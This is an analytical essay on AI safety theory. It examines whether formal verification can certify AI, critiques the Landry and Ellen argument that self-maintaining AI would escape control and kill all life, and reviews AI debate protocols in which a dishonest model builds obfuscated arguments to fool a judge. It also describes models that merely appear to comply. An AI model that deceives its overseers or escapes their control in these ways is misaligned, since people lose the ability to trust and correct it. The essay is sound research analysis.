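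This advice depends on how much assurance people need. Kang and Kim define assurance as having a proof and allow no degrees of it, so by their definition, passing a million tests gives no assurance about the next input. Statisticians would disagree, because if more than one input in 100,000 caused a failure, the chance of passing a million random tests would be less than one in 20,000. Passing is useful evidence if the inputs in use resemble those in the tests, but poor evidence if an attacker or a capable AI system is looking for an input that fails.

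A valid proof guarantees a safe deployment only if four further conditions hold. Suppose someone proves that a hospital pump never delivers more than 10 ml of a drug in an hour.

| Condition | How it could fail for the pump |
|---|---|
| The verifier is sound, so it accepts only real proofs | A bug lets it accept a proof with a wrong step |
| The theory behind the proof is consistent | The axioms contradict each other, so they also prove false statements |
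| The mathematical definitions capture what people mean by safety | The pump delivers all 10 ml in one minute, which is dangerous |
| The model matches the deployed system | The valve always closes in the model, but the real one sticks |

The proof establishes none of these conditions. The correctness proof for the Lean checker con-leche addresses the first, but it relies on the consistency of set theory. Consistency is enough for a safety claim because if a proved claim were false, some run would violate it. The theory could then also prove the violation through a step-by-step calculation of the run, which would make the theory inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, but mathematicians have studied the standard theories for a century, and every proof in them carries the same risk.

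The last two conditions are more likely to fail, because each new system needs its own definition of safety and its own model. That the model matches the system is a bridging assumption, which only observation of the real system can test. Theorems about prime numbers don't need this assumption, because they aren't about a deployed system.

### Systems too capable to verify

Pessimists can accept all of this and reply that the systems people worry about won't belong to any class that engineers can verify. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change would take the state of the world as its input, and they believe such restrictions would make it useless for these problems.

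In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues against Melo and colleagues. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, though intractable in the worst case. But a general AI might rewrite itself, and a certificate for the old version does not cover the new one. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain update rules, no procedure can predict for every program whether its next update will preserve a safety property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

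The theorem is Rice's theorem again, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a system answers every question with 1, each update adds 1 to its answer, and the safety property is that the system answers every question. To meet the theorem's conditions, let the update rule also make any system that gives different answers to different questions hang on some of them in its next version. The original system's answers change at every update, yet it is easy to prove that every version answers every question. A self-modifying AI could similarly accept only changes that come with a proof that they preserve some property. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the result doesn't show that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

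The remaining claim, about which systems engineers will be able to verify, is empirical, and the pessimists may well be right about it. Developers train large neural networks instead of designing them around an invariant, and nobody has a precise definition of harm to humans. Restricting developers to systems they can verify can also exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested a simple rule that approves only systems with no forbidden operation anywhere in them. It approved 72% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47% of those with five. A cleverer rule would do better, but if the trend continued for much larger systems, a company might have to give up most of what makes its AI useful to verify it.

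The halting problem can't settle whether safe AI is possible, because it applies equally to the ordinary software that engineers have verified. To support their claim, pessimists would have to show that as systems become more capable, verification gets harder faster than methods improve, or else rely on non-mathematical arguments that advanced AI is uncontrollable. Optimists also have to support their claim, since nobody has yet proved a broadly capable AI system safe.

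## Long chains of argument: the claim that advanced AI can never be controlled

The halting-problem argument rests on a short, valid proof that some people apply too broadly. Forrest Landry, who writes on metaphysics, and Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research programmes, reach an equally pessimistic conclusion by a much longer chain of argument. They argue that an AI system able to maintain itself would eventually change the world in ways that kill all humans, and that no method of control could prevent this. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory of that name, concludes that the only way to be safe from such a system is not to build it.

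A substrate is the material something is made of. Turner and colleagues' theorem is about agents that choose to keep their options open, but the machines in this theory need not choose anything. Suppose a new type of robot part happens to dry the air around it, and dry air makes these parts last longer. These parts will become more common even if nobody planned it. Landry and Ellen expect many such changes to move the environment towards what machines need and away from what people need.

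### The argument in nine steps

Will Petillo summarised the theory in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, and Ellen checked that the summary was accurate. Petillo doesn't say whether he believes the argument. He aims only to show that it is plausible, but notes that some researchers exploring it have called it provably true.

Petillo's summary defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself. Ellen prefers the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as machinery that learns and needs no people to operate it or replace its parts. Ellen calls AGI safe only if there is a guaranteed upper limit on the chance that it eventually makes human life impossible.

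Petillo numbers the nine steps that follow but does not sort them by type. Seven of them are factual claims.

| Step | Claim | Type | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment | Factual | Sensors and actuators are noisy, and models simplify |
| 2 | Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even the ASI can't foresee | Factual, partly derived from 1 | Errors grow with scale, interacting parts and feedback |
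| 3 | Some of these effects make subsystems more growth-oriented than the ASI intended | Factual | Analogies with cancer and parasites |
| 4 | Evolutionary selection favours those subsystems | Factual | General principles of natural selection |
| 5 | Preserving the ASI's goals takes more control than any system can have | Factual | A comparison with chaotic systems in physics |
| 6 | Growth-oriented goals and subsystems gradually replace the original ones | Derived from 3, 4 and 5 | |
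| 7 | Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs | Factual | Making chips takes deadly heat and chemicals, and industry harms the environment |
| 8 | Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things | Factual | Arguments made elsewhere, such as that machines reproduce faster |
| 9 | The ASI eventually destroys all biological life, whatever its original goals | Derived from 6, 7 and 8 | |

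The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is plausible for a very large system that keeps changing. The fourth is close to true by definition, since whatever grows and copies itself more becomes more common unless something stops it.

The seventh step is weaker than it looks. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen points out that people need roughly room temperature, while hardware tolerates a much wider range. But a machine that works well at room temperature has no need to change it, and a chip factory can keep its heat and chemicals inside the building. Ellen anticipates part of this reply, saying that temperature is a misleading example because it can be measured and controlled, and that the real danger comes from innumerable subtler conditions that no control system could track. The argument for incompatibility then depends on conditions that nobody has identified.

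The argument also needs a timescale, because in infinite time almost anything possible will happen. According to Ellen, Landry estimates that selection among machine parts would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen gives reasons why this selection would be faster than biological evolution. For example, factories can produce hardware in days or months, while people take decades to raise children. None of these reasons leads to the figure of 500 years.

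### The missing proof of the fifth step

Ellen and several readers agree that the crux is the fifth step, the claim that an ASI would always need more control than it could have. Petillo writes that proving this is beyond the scope of his post, and he offers an intuition instead.

The pressure of a gas is predictable because the chaotic movements of its molecules average out. But nobody can predict the paths of three bodies orbiting one another for long, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, an error of one part in a billion takes about 30 days to become as large as the quantity measured. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten days. If the world is more like the three bodies than the gas, even a superintelligent AI can't foresee the effects of what it does.

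This is a good argument about prediction, but control often needs much less prediction. Nobody can predict a bicycle's exact wobbles a minute ahead, but cyclists stay upright by correcting each wobble as it comes. Ellen's own account describes control as a feedback loop of this kind, with sensing, modelling, simulating, comparing and correcting. The fifth step therefore requires lethal effects that the loop misses or detects too late to correct, and chaos alone doesn't establish that such effects exist.

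Several readers made a similar objection. One pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that an ASI could spend extra resources on backups so that small errors cancel out. A defender of the theory answered with the example of the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though the company and its regulator had procedures meant to prevent this. The defender argued that controls fail wherever nobody thought to look, and that an ASI that keeps learning will keep creating such places. The example shows that control is incomplete, but not that failures accumulate, because investigators can find out why a door came off and engineers can change the design.

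Another reader gave the example of semiconductor factories, where failures don't accumulate to the point of killing everyone inside. Ellen's reply is one of the best arguments for the theory. Factories and their suppliers need healthy workers, so a factory that poisons too many people stops running. This protects people even from dangers no safety officer has identified. In a machine economy that needs no workers, people would lose that protection, leaving only deliberate control. This is a reason to think control would be harder, but it doesn't establish the fifth step's claim that control would be impossible.

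The two sides also disagree about error correction. A critic described a large population of AI copies that check one another's entire software and shut down any copy that has changed. If each of three copies has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault, a majority vote goes wrong only about 3 times in a million, and adding copies reduces this very quickly. Ellen accepts that such methods work for flipped bits, but not that they extend to a whole automated economy, where it is much less clear what counts as an error. Ellen also argues that a checker removes the variants it can detect and leaves the undetectable ones to spread. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in a similar way, so this is a real problem for the critic's calculation, because the surviving faults are no longer independent. But it arises only where undetected variants can copy themselves, which designers might be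 able to prevent.

### Workarounds and the charge of circularity

The critic who proposed the population of copies also listed ways a well-intentioned superintelligence might avoid the argument's conclusion. It could keep most of its infrastructure on planets without people, move to a biological substrate, or copy whatever keeps human civilisation going. If it found no solution, it could shut itself down. The critic observed that one workable option would be enough to defeat the argument.

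Ellen replied that this assumes the conclusion, because the critic keeps describing the system as aligned when, under the theory, it couldn't stay aligned. The reply is only partly fair. According to the ninth step, the outcome is the same whatever goals the system starts with, so a critic may ask what a system that starts with good goals would do. But the critic can't assume that the system keeps those goals while it carries out the plan, and they have more time to change during a plan that takes centuries than during a quick shutdown.

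Shutdown raises another problem for the theory, because an aligned ASI might choose it. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one reader compared the ASI to a villager who learns that he will turn into a werewolf and kill everyone he loves. If he cared about the others, he would kill himself first. The reader argued that if people can work out that an ASI wouldn't stay safe, an aligned ASI could too. A defender objected that an ASI that discovers alignment is impossible might stop caring about people. That could happen, but it isn't one of the nine steps. Ellen says the theory is about AGI that continues to exist, so an AI that switches itself off would not contradict it. Landry and Ellen would also need to assume that the ASI stays on to conclude that building one must end in extinction.

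### Complaints about the method

Landry's own writing is harder to check than Petillo's summary. In one essay, he claims that it is "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI is "100% impossible", and he compares his proof technique to Galois theory, which explains why fifth-degree equations have no general formula of the usual kind. A well-known alignment researcher who read the essay would have welcomed an argument of that type but found no mathematics in it. The essay alluded to other theorems without applying them and relied on undefined terms such as "IM triple". The researcher thought most scientists would dismiss it as crankery, and added that nobody can predict the long-term effects of having a child either. A second critic looked through a 134-page version of Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics and couldn't make sense of it.

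Ellen answered that the critics had read a few pages of fifteen years' work and had not engaged with the reasoning. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem would have failed the same test, Ellen argued, because Gödel had to invent unfamiliar methods to prove it. Ellen rejected the comparison with the child because a child is made of the same material as its parents and needs the same conditions to live, while a machine is not and does not. Ellen also complained of a double standard, since nobody had asked for a proof when the alignment researcher wrote that it "feels" as though avoiding serious misalignment should be possible.

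This last complaint is partly fair, since nobody has proved that alignment is possible. But reporting a feeling is a much weaker claim than reporting certainty, so it needs less proof. The comparison with Gödel is less convincing, because Gödel published the proof of his main theorem in 1931 and any patient logician could check it for mistakes. When a reader of Petillo's summary asked for a link to the proof of the fifth step, Ellen replied that the answer would "sound unsatisfying" and gave no link. Ellen explained that people rarely understand the argument without long conversations, and that these usually fail unless the listener puts in at least a fifth of the time Ellen does.

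Some correct arguments probably are that hard to convey. But Harwood and Gillen could refute the 9ε theorem about natural latents because Wentworth and Lorell had written out every step of the proof. If an argument reaches people mainly through conversation, its defenders can always say that a critic who finds a flaw has misunderstood it, and outsiders can't tell whether this is true.

Landry and Ellen have responded to some of these complaints. They now write "formal reasoning" where they used to write "proof", and Ellen has produced at least seven summaries in more familiar terms.

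### An attempt to put the argument into mathematics

In late 2024 Ellen advertised a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms volunteer research teams. The announcement, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, acknowledges that "no theorem has been constructed in mathematical notation" that proves the claim from sound premises. Landry had formalised his reasoning in computer programs and his own analytical language, but other researchers could not follow it in that form. The team included Anders Sandberg, known for his work on catastrophic risk, who needed eight hours of conversation to understand the model. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* also lists Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu as team members.

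The model takes its name from hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one bit changes about half the output. Sandberg describes a toy version in which simple functions with yes/no inputs and outputs stand for the AI and for the system that keeps it aligned. Each function has a level of complexity and a level of "hashiness", which is how much it mixes information. Sandberg asks when the second function can keep the first one's outputs acceptable.

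The relevance of a theorem about this model to AI would depend on where the scrambling happens. Suppose a machine uses a hash function to turn its input into a number from 0 to 255, and only numbers above 250 are harmful. You can't predict which inputs lead to harm without running the function, but a simple gate that blocks every number above 250 makes the machine safe. Now suppose the harmful numbers are scattered at random over the whole range. The gate then needs a list of them, and for a machine with 300-bit outputs no list could be long enough. So the project would have to show that harmful and harmless actions in the real world are mixed in this second way, a bridging assumption that the mathematics can't supply. Ellen seems to recognise this need when asking how mixed the lethal and non-lethal outputs are.

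According to the announcement, the team planned to have at least one draft paper by April 2025. Even a successful proof would cover only the claim that AGI can't be contained. The team left the second half of the argument, that AGI would converge on conditions lethal to humans, for later work. One sceptic who had read the research proposal expected the team to prove something like Rice's theorem, and thought the result would be only slightly relevant because its premises would be too strong.

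### How doubt accumulates along a chain

Readers who find every step of a long argument convincing may still be wrong to accept its conclusion. If an argument has 70 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. For an argument with only five premises, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

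Real steps are seldom independent. The same misunderstanding may lie behind ten of them, so that they all fail together, and the whole chain is then more likely to hold than the multiplication suggests. If you know only that each of the 70 steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole chain holds could be anywhere from 30%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 99%, if they all always do. For the five premises the range is 50% to 90%. The correct method is to estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier ones are true, and to multiply those probabilities.

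Suppose a sympathetic reader gives six of the seven factual claims in Petillo's list a 95% chance each, and the fifth, which has no published proof, a 50% chance. If each chance assumes that the earlier claims are true, the argument has about a 37% chance of being sound. Most of the doubt comes from the fifth claim, so the reader would learn far more from a proof of it than from better evidence for the other six. A claim of "100% impossible" requires certainty at every step.

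Sandberg had worked on a related problem long before he met Landry's argument. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), he, Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand asked how much to trust a calculation which finds that some disaster is extremely unlikely. Their main example was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

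P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose physicists calculate that the chance of disaster is 1 in a billion, but their argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The total chance of disaster is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

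The formula also works for arguments that predict disaster. Let X be the claim that a self-sustaining AI would eventually kill everyone, and suppose a reader would give X a 20% probability if Landry's argument turned out to be flawed. A 37% chance that the argument is sound raises the probability of X to about 50%, while a 1% chance raises it only to about 21%. In both cases, the reader has to base the 20% estimate on something other than Landry's argument.

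### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith organised his argument so that readers could do this kind of calculation themselves. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the probability of a catastrophe by 2070. It gives a probability for each of its six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
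| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
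| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's premises are no easier to prove than Landry's, but anyone who disagrees can say where and by how much. For example, a reader who is sure of the first two premises and accepts Carlsmith's figures for the other four gets an overall estimate of about 10%. Carlsmith later raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%.

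Some critics think this format makes the answer too low. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives the probability of the whole claim if each one is correct, but people tend to avoid figures close to 100%, and they forget how much the earlier stages tell them about the later ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived the first four stages is evidently popular, so his chance of surviving the fifth is much better than even.

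A list of stages also leaves out other routes to the same result. Nate Soares objected to Carlsmith's format partly because one could equally well list everything that has to go right. If human survival requires six things, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 26%. Carlsmith's figures imply about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe he describes. Each list looks reasonable by itself, so a careful forecaster would write both and try to work out why they disagree.

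These criticisms don't help Landry and Ellen much. A forecaster who estimates a risk at 5% may have lost some probability between stages and set the figure too low, but Landry and Ellen claim certainty, which requires every stage to be free of doubt. The point about other routes does help them, because their conclusion may still be true for other reasons even if their argument fails.

### Another route to a similar conclusion

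Evolutionary pressure on AI is one possible reason, and it doesn't depend on Landry's fifth step. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a separate mathematical model of this pressure. In the model, some copies of an AI use resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. Selection should remove helping, because it leaves fewer resources for copying. But copies that share the same software can all fail at once, and people may prefer to restore the ones that helped them.

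A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. In nine years out of ten, self-directed copies triple and helpful ones double. In the tenth year everything fails, and people restore only the helpful copies.

| Share of helpful copies | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | The lineage dies out |
| 30% | About 2,288-fold |
| All | 512-fold |

Natural selection therefore favours a lineage in which 30% of the copies are helpful, although no copy has to care about people. The result changes if a quarter of the self-directed copies also come back after a failure, because people restore them by mistake or the AI can repair itself. A lineage with no helpful copies then grows fastest, by a factor of about 4,900, and selection removes the helpful copies.

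Lo and Zhao prove that their own model has thresholds of this kind, one for how accurately people choose what to restore and one for how well AI can recover without human help. They also find that selection may favour some helpfulness but too little for humans to survive. If AI can expand without human help, the human population can die out when helpful behaviour is lost. If AI can't restore itself, it weakens as the human population declines, and under the model's assumptions it can't drive humans to extinction.

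The result supports Ellen's point about the factories, since people in the model are safest while machines depend on them. But extinction follows only under stated conditions. Lo and Zhao find that human control can establish helpful behaviour, although this behaviour may fade once the restrictions end. They also find that overly strong penalties can favour systems that merely appear to comply. They recommend developing accurate evaluation and targeted rewards while people still decide which systems to run. Landry and Ellen would regard that as futile, but they would need the proof of their fifth step to show that it is.

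## AI debate: a theorem tested by experiments

Landry and Ellen believe that nobody could keep control of a machine far more capable than its overseers. Such a machine would be hard to supervise even during training, because developers train a model by rewarding good answers, and they can't do that correctly if they can't tell whether an answer is good. To address this problem, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI models argue for different answers in front of a human judge, with training rewarding the model the judge prefers. The judge may know less about the subject than either model, but each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

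"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, instead of comparing every possible destination. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

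### The 2018 theorem

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much more time or memory a program needs as the question gets longer. A program takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. It uses polynomial memory if the storage it needs stays within the same kind of limit.

| Class | Definition | Example | Help a polynomial-time judge needs |
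|---|---|---|---|
| P | A program can find the answer in polynomial time | Is this number prime? | None |
| NP | A program can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time | Does this sudoku have a solution? | One model that supplies the proof |
| PSPACE | A program can find the answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can Black force a win at Go within a set number of moves? | Two models that debate |

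The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns gives the right answer. The proof is short because it uses a textbook result. Any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a turn-based game between two players. The first player can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes", and a polynomial-time program can check who won. Alice plays one side, Bob the other, and the judge runs the check. Every problem in PSPACE has a program that solves it given enough time, so the halting problem is no obstacle here.

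In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to split her count into two halves, and Bob chooses the half he disputes.

| Alice's disputed claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, and 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
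| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, and 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that the numbers in each row add up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob can keep picking a half with a false count until only one number is left. Each split halves the range, so 100 splits are enough for a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which no judge could count directly.

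Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and say that whether debate works in practice is an empirical question. Applying the theorem to real systems requires three premises.

| Premise | In the theorem | With real models and people |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters play optimally | They have unlimited computing power | Training may produce weaker or different strategies |
| The judge is reliable | A program decides the final claim without error | People have biases and may not understand the claim |
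| An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument | This follows from unlimited computing power | Both debaters may know there is a flaw but not where it is |

The third premise is easy to miss because the theorem doesn't state it separately. A debater with unlimited computing power can find any flaw, but one with limited power may not.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. With six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two programs that saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The true digit beat every false digit for 88.9% of images. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

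The programs searched through possible games with full access to the judge, so their play was close to the optimal play that the theorem assumes. The setting also favoured honesty because neither program could lie about a pixel and the liar had to choose its false digit in advance. When the liar did not have to choose in advance, the judge's accuracy with four pixels was only 59.7%.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

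*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tried debate in 2019 with people in place of the models. They used short, tricky physics questions. For example, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts? One debater argued honestly for the right answer (it stays the same) and the other for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

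Early debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater dodged questions, changed the subject, or claimed to have meant something else. The team therefore made the debaters break their arguments into short claims and pursue one at a time. They also introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what happened later, so a dishonest debater who keeps changing the meaning of a claim is likely to give inconsistent answers. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can handle from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class.

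These rules did not solve another problem, obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. In their simplest example, a large number N is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that N is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which, and that could take longer than the age of the universe.

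Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks supporting claims that would be true if the wrong answer were right, and that each have about a 50% chance of being true anyway. With ten independent claims, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is false, but even the debater doesn't know which.

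The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones are long too. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up already had about 30 claims with less than half the argument written out. Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Telling this argument from an honest one would take hundreds of checks, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

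Irving and others had raised the possibility years earlier. The trials showed that people could construct such arguments in ordinary language, without special mathematics. They did not measure how often judges would be fooled or test whether trained models would discover the tactic. But a few clear examples are enough to refute the premise that an honest debater can always find the flaw. The 2018 theorem remains true, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor N.

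### Writing out the whole argument

The first theoretical reply was *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the source of the debate theorem that DeepMind researchers formalised in Lean. Alice has to write out her complete argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can find a mistake by reading the argument through, so he needs only polynomial time, and the guarantee holds even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

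Human opinions vary, so the theorem guarantees only that the judge reaches the right verdict at least 60% of the time. A majority vote over 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

The theorem also relies on the stability assumption in the Lean version. It requires that if the probabilities of the individual judgements all shift by at most some amount, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most K times that amount. An argument in which 1,000 judgements must all be correct is unstable. If each judgement's chance of being correct drops from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that all of them are correct drops from 100% to 37%, so K must be more than 600.

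The number of human judgements grows with the square of K. For K = 1, the protocol as printed already takes about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. Such constants are usually far from the best possible, and the Lean version uses different ones, but "a constant number of judgements" can still be a very large number.

The most restrictive assumption is that Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-readable version of a computation may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. Similarly, a physicist may see the answer to the ice cube question at once but need pages to justify it to a beginner. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the shortcut that made the prime-counting debate efficient.

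### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, restore the shortcut and change who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is higher or lower than Bob's estimate. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the judge decides only the last subclaim reached.

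Suppose Alice makes a false argument with three subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 2/3 probability of being true. If Alice bets that one of these probabilities is too low, she gains 1/3 when the subclaim is true and loses 2/3 when it is false. Her average gain is 2/3 × 1/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 0. To make a profit, she would have to know where the flaw is. Bob therefore no longer needs to find the flaw and only has to be about as uncertain as Alice about where it is.

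But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose all three subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them. Bob can deny the conclusion by insisting that exactly one subclaim is false and giving each a 2/3 chance of being true, so each of his probabilities is wrong by only 1/3. If any two subclaims were enough, his probabilities would have to be wrong by an average of 2/3 for him to deny the conclusion, and Alice could win more by betting against him.

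Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The argument that needs all three subclaims has ρ = 3, and the one that needs any two has ρ = 1.5.

The theorem guarantees Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels in the argument, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable way of dividing the problem. It also shows that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average reward close to that figure multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Against such a Bob, she therefore earns the full 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ only if she is right almost every time. For three levels, the guaranteed reward is about 1/5 if ρ = 1.5 and 1/81 if ρ = 3.

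Debate needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If the only available arguments are unstable, Alice loses even when she is right, so developers miss some correct answers but don't reward false ones. The stability requirement suits conclusions that rest on many studies better than it suits mathematical proofs, where one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Lean could check the mathematical subclaims instead.

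Guaranteeing correct answers to more than 95% of questions with three levels and ρ = 3 requires each condition to fail on at most about one question in 8,000. The extra computation Bob needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims. The bound on it contains a factor of 512 for three subclaims at each level and about a billion for ten.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find one. It constructs Bob using a procedure that nobody can run, because each step needs the correct answers. Whether the debaters will play optimally therefore remains partly open, even though the theorem no longer requires unlimited computing power.

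An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using each subclaim's probability given the answers to others, but the proof needed each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's current authors, found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected theorem. Careful readers also caught the error in the natural latents theorem, but here changing a definition was enough to save the result.

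### Can a weaker judge follow a debate?

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts experiments led by Julian Michael in 2023, and by Akbir Khan and by Zachary Kenton in 2024, that found judges more accurate with debate than with consultancy, provided the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In Michael's and Khan's experiments, the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, so a debater could often refute a lie with a quotation. Kenton's team found that, without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. These early results are good evidence that debate can reveal hidden facts, but weaker evidence that it helps a judge reason.

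*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the harder case. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the same strong model defended its solution without a critic. Because the model never had to defend an answer it had not given, consultancy was a stronger baseline than in some earlier work. The score in the last column of the table gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

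| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

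The small changes in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Once the critic had given its opinion, the judge checked the solution much less often and treated that opinion as evidence in itself. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. These differences bear on the premises that someone can find the flaw and that the judge can recognise it. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

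Rebuttals also made no measurable difference in the experiment, so one critique was as useful as a longer debate. The 2018 theorem depends on many rounds, since an answer followed by one criticism covers only a small part of PSPACE. The experiment therefore supports using a critic but provides little evidence for the long debates in the theorem.

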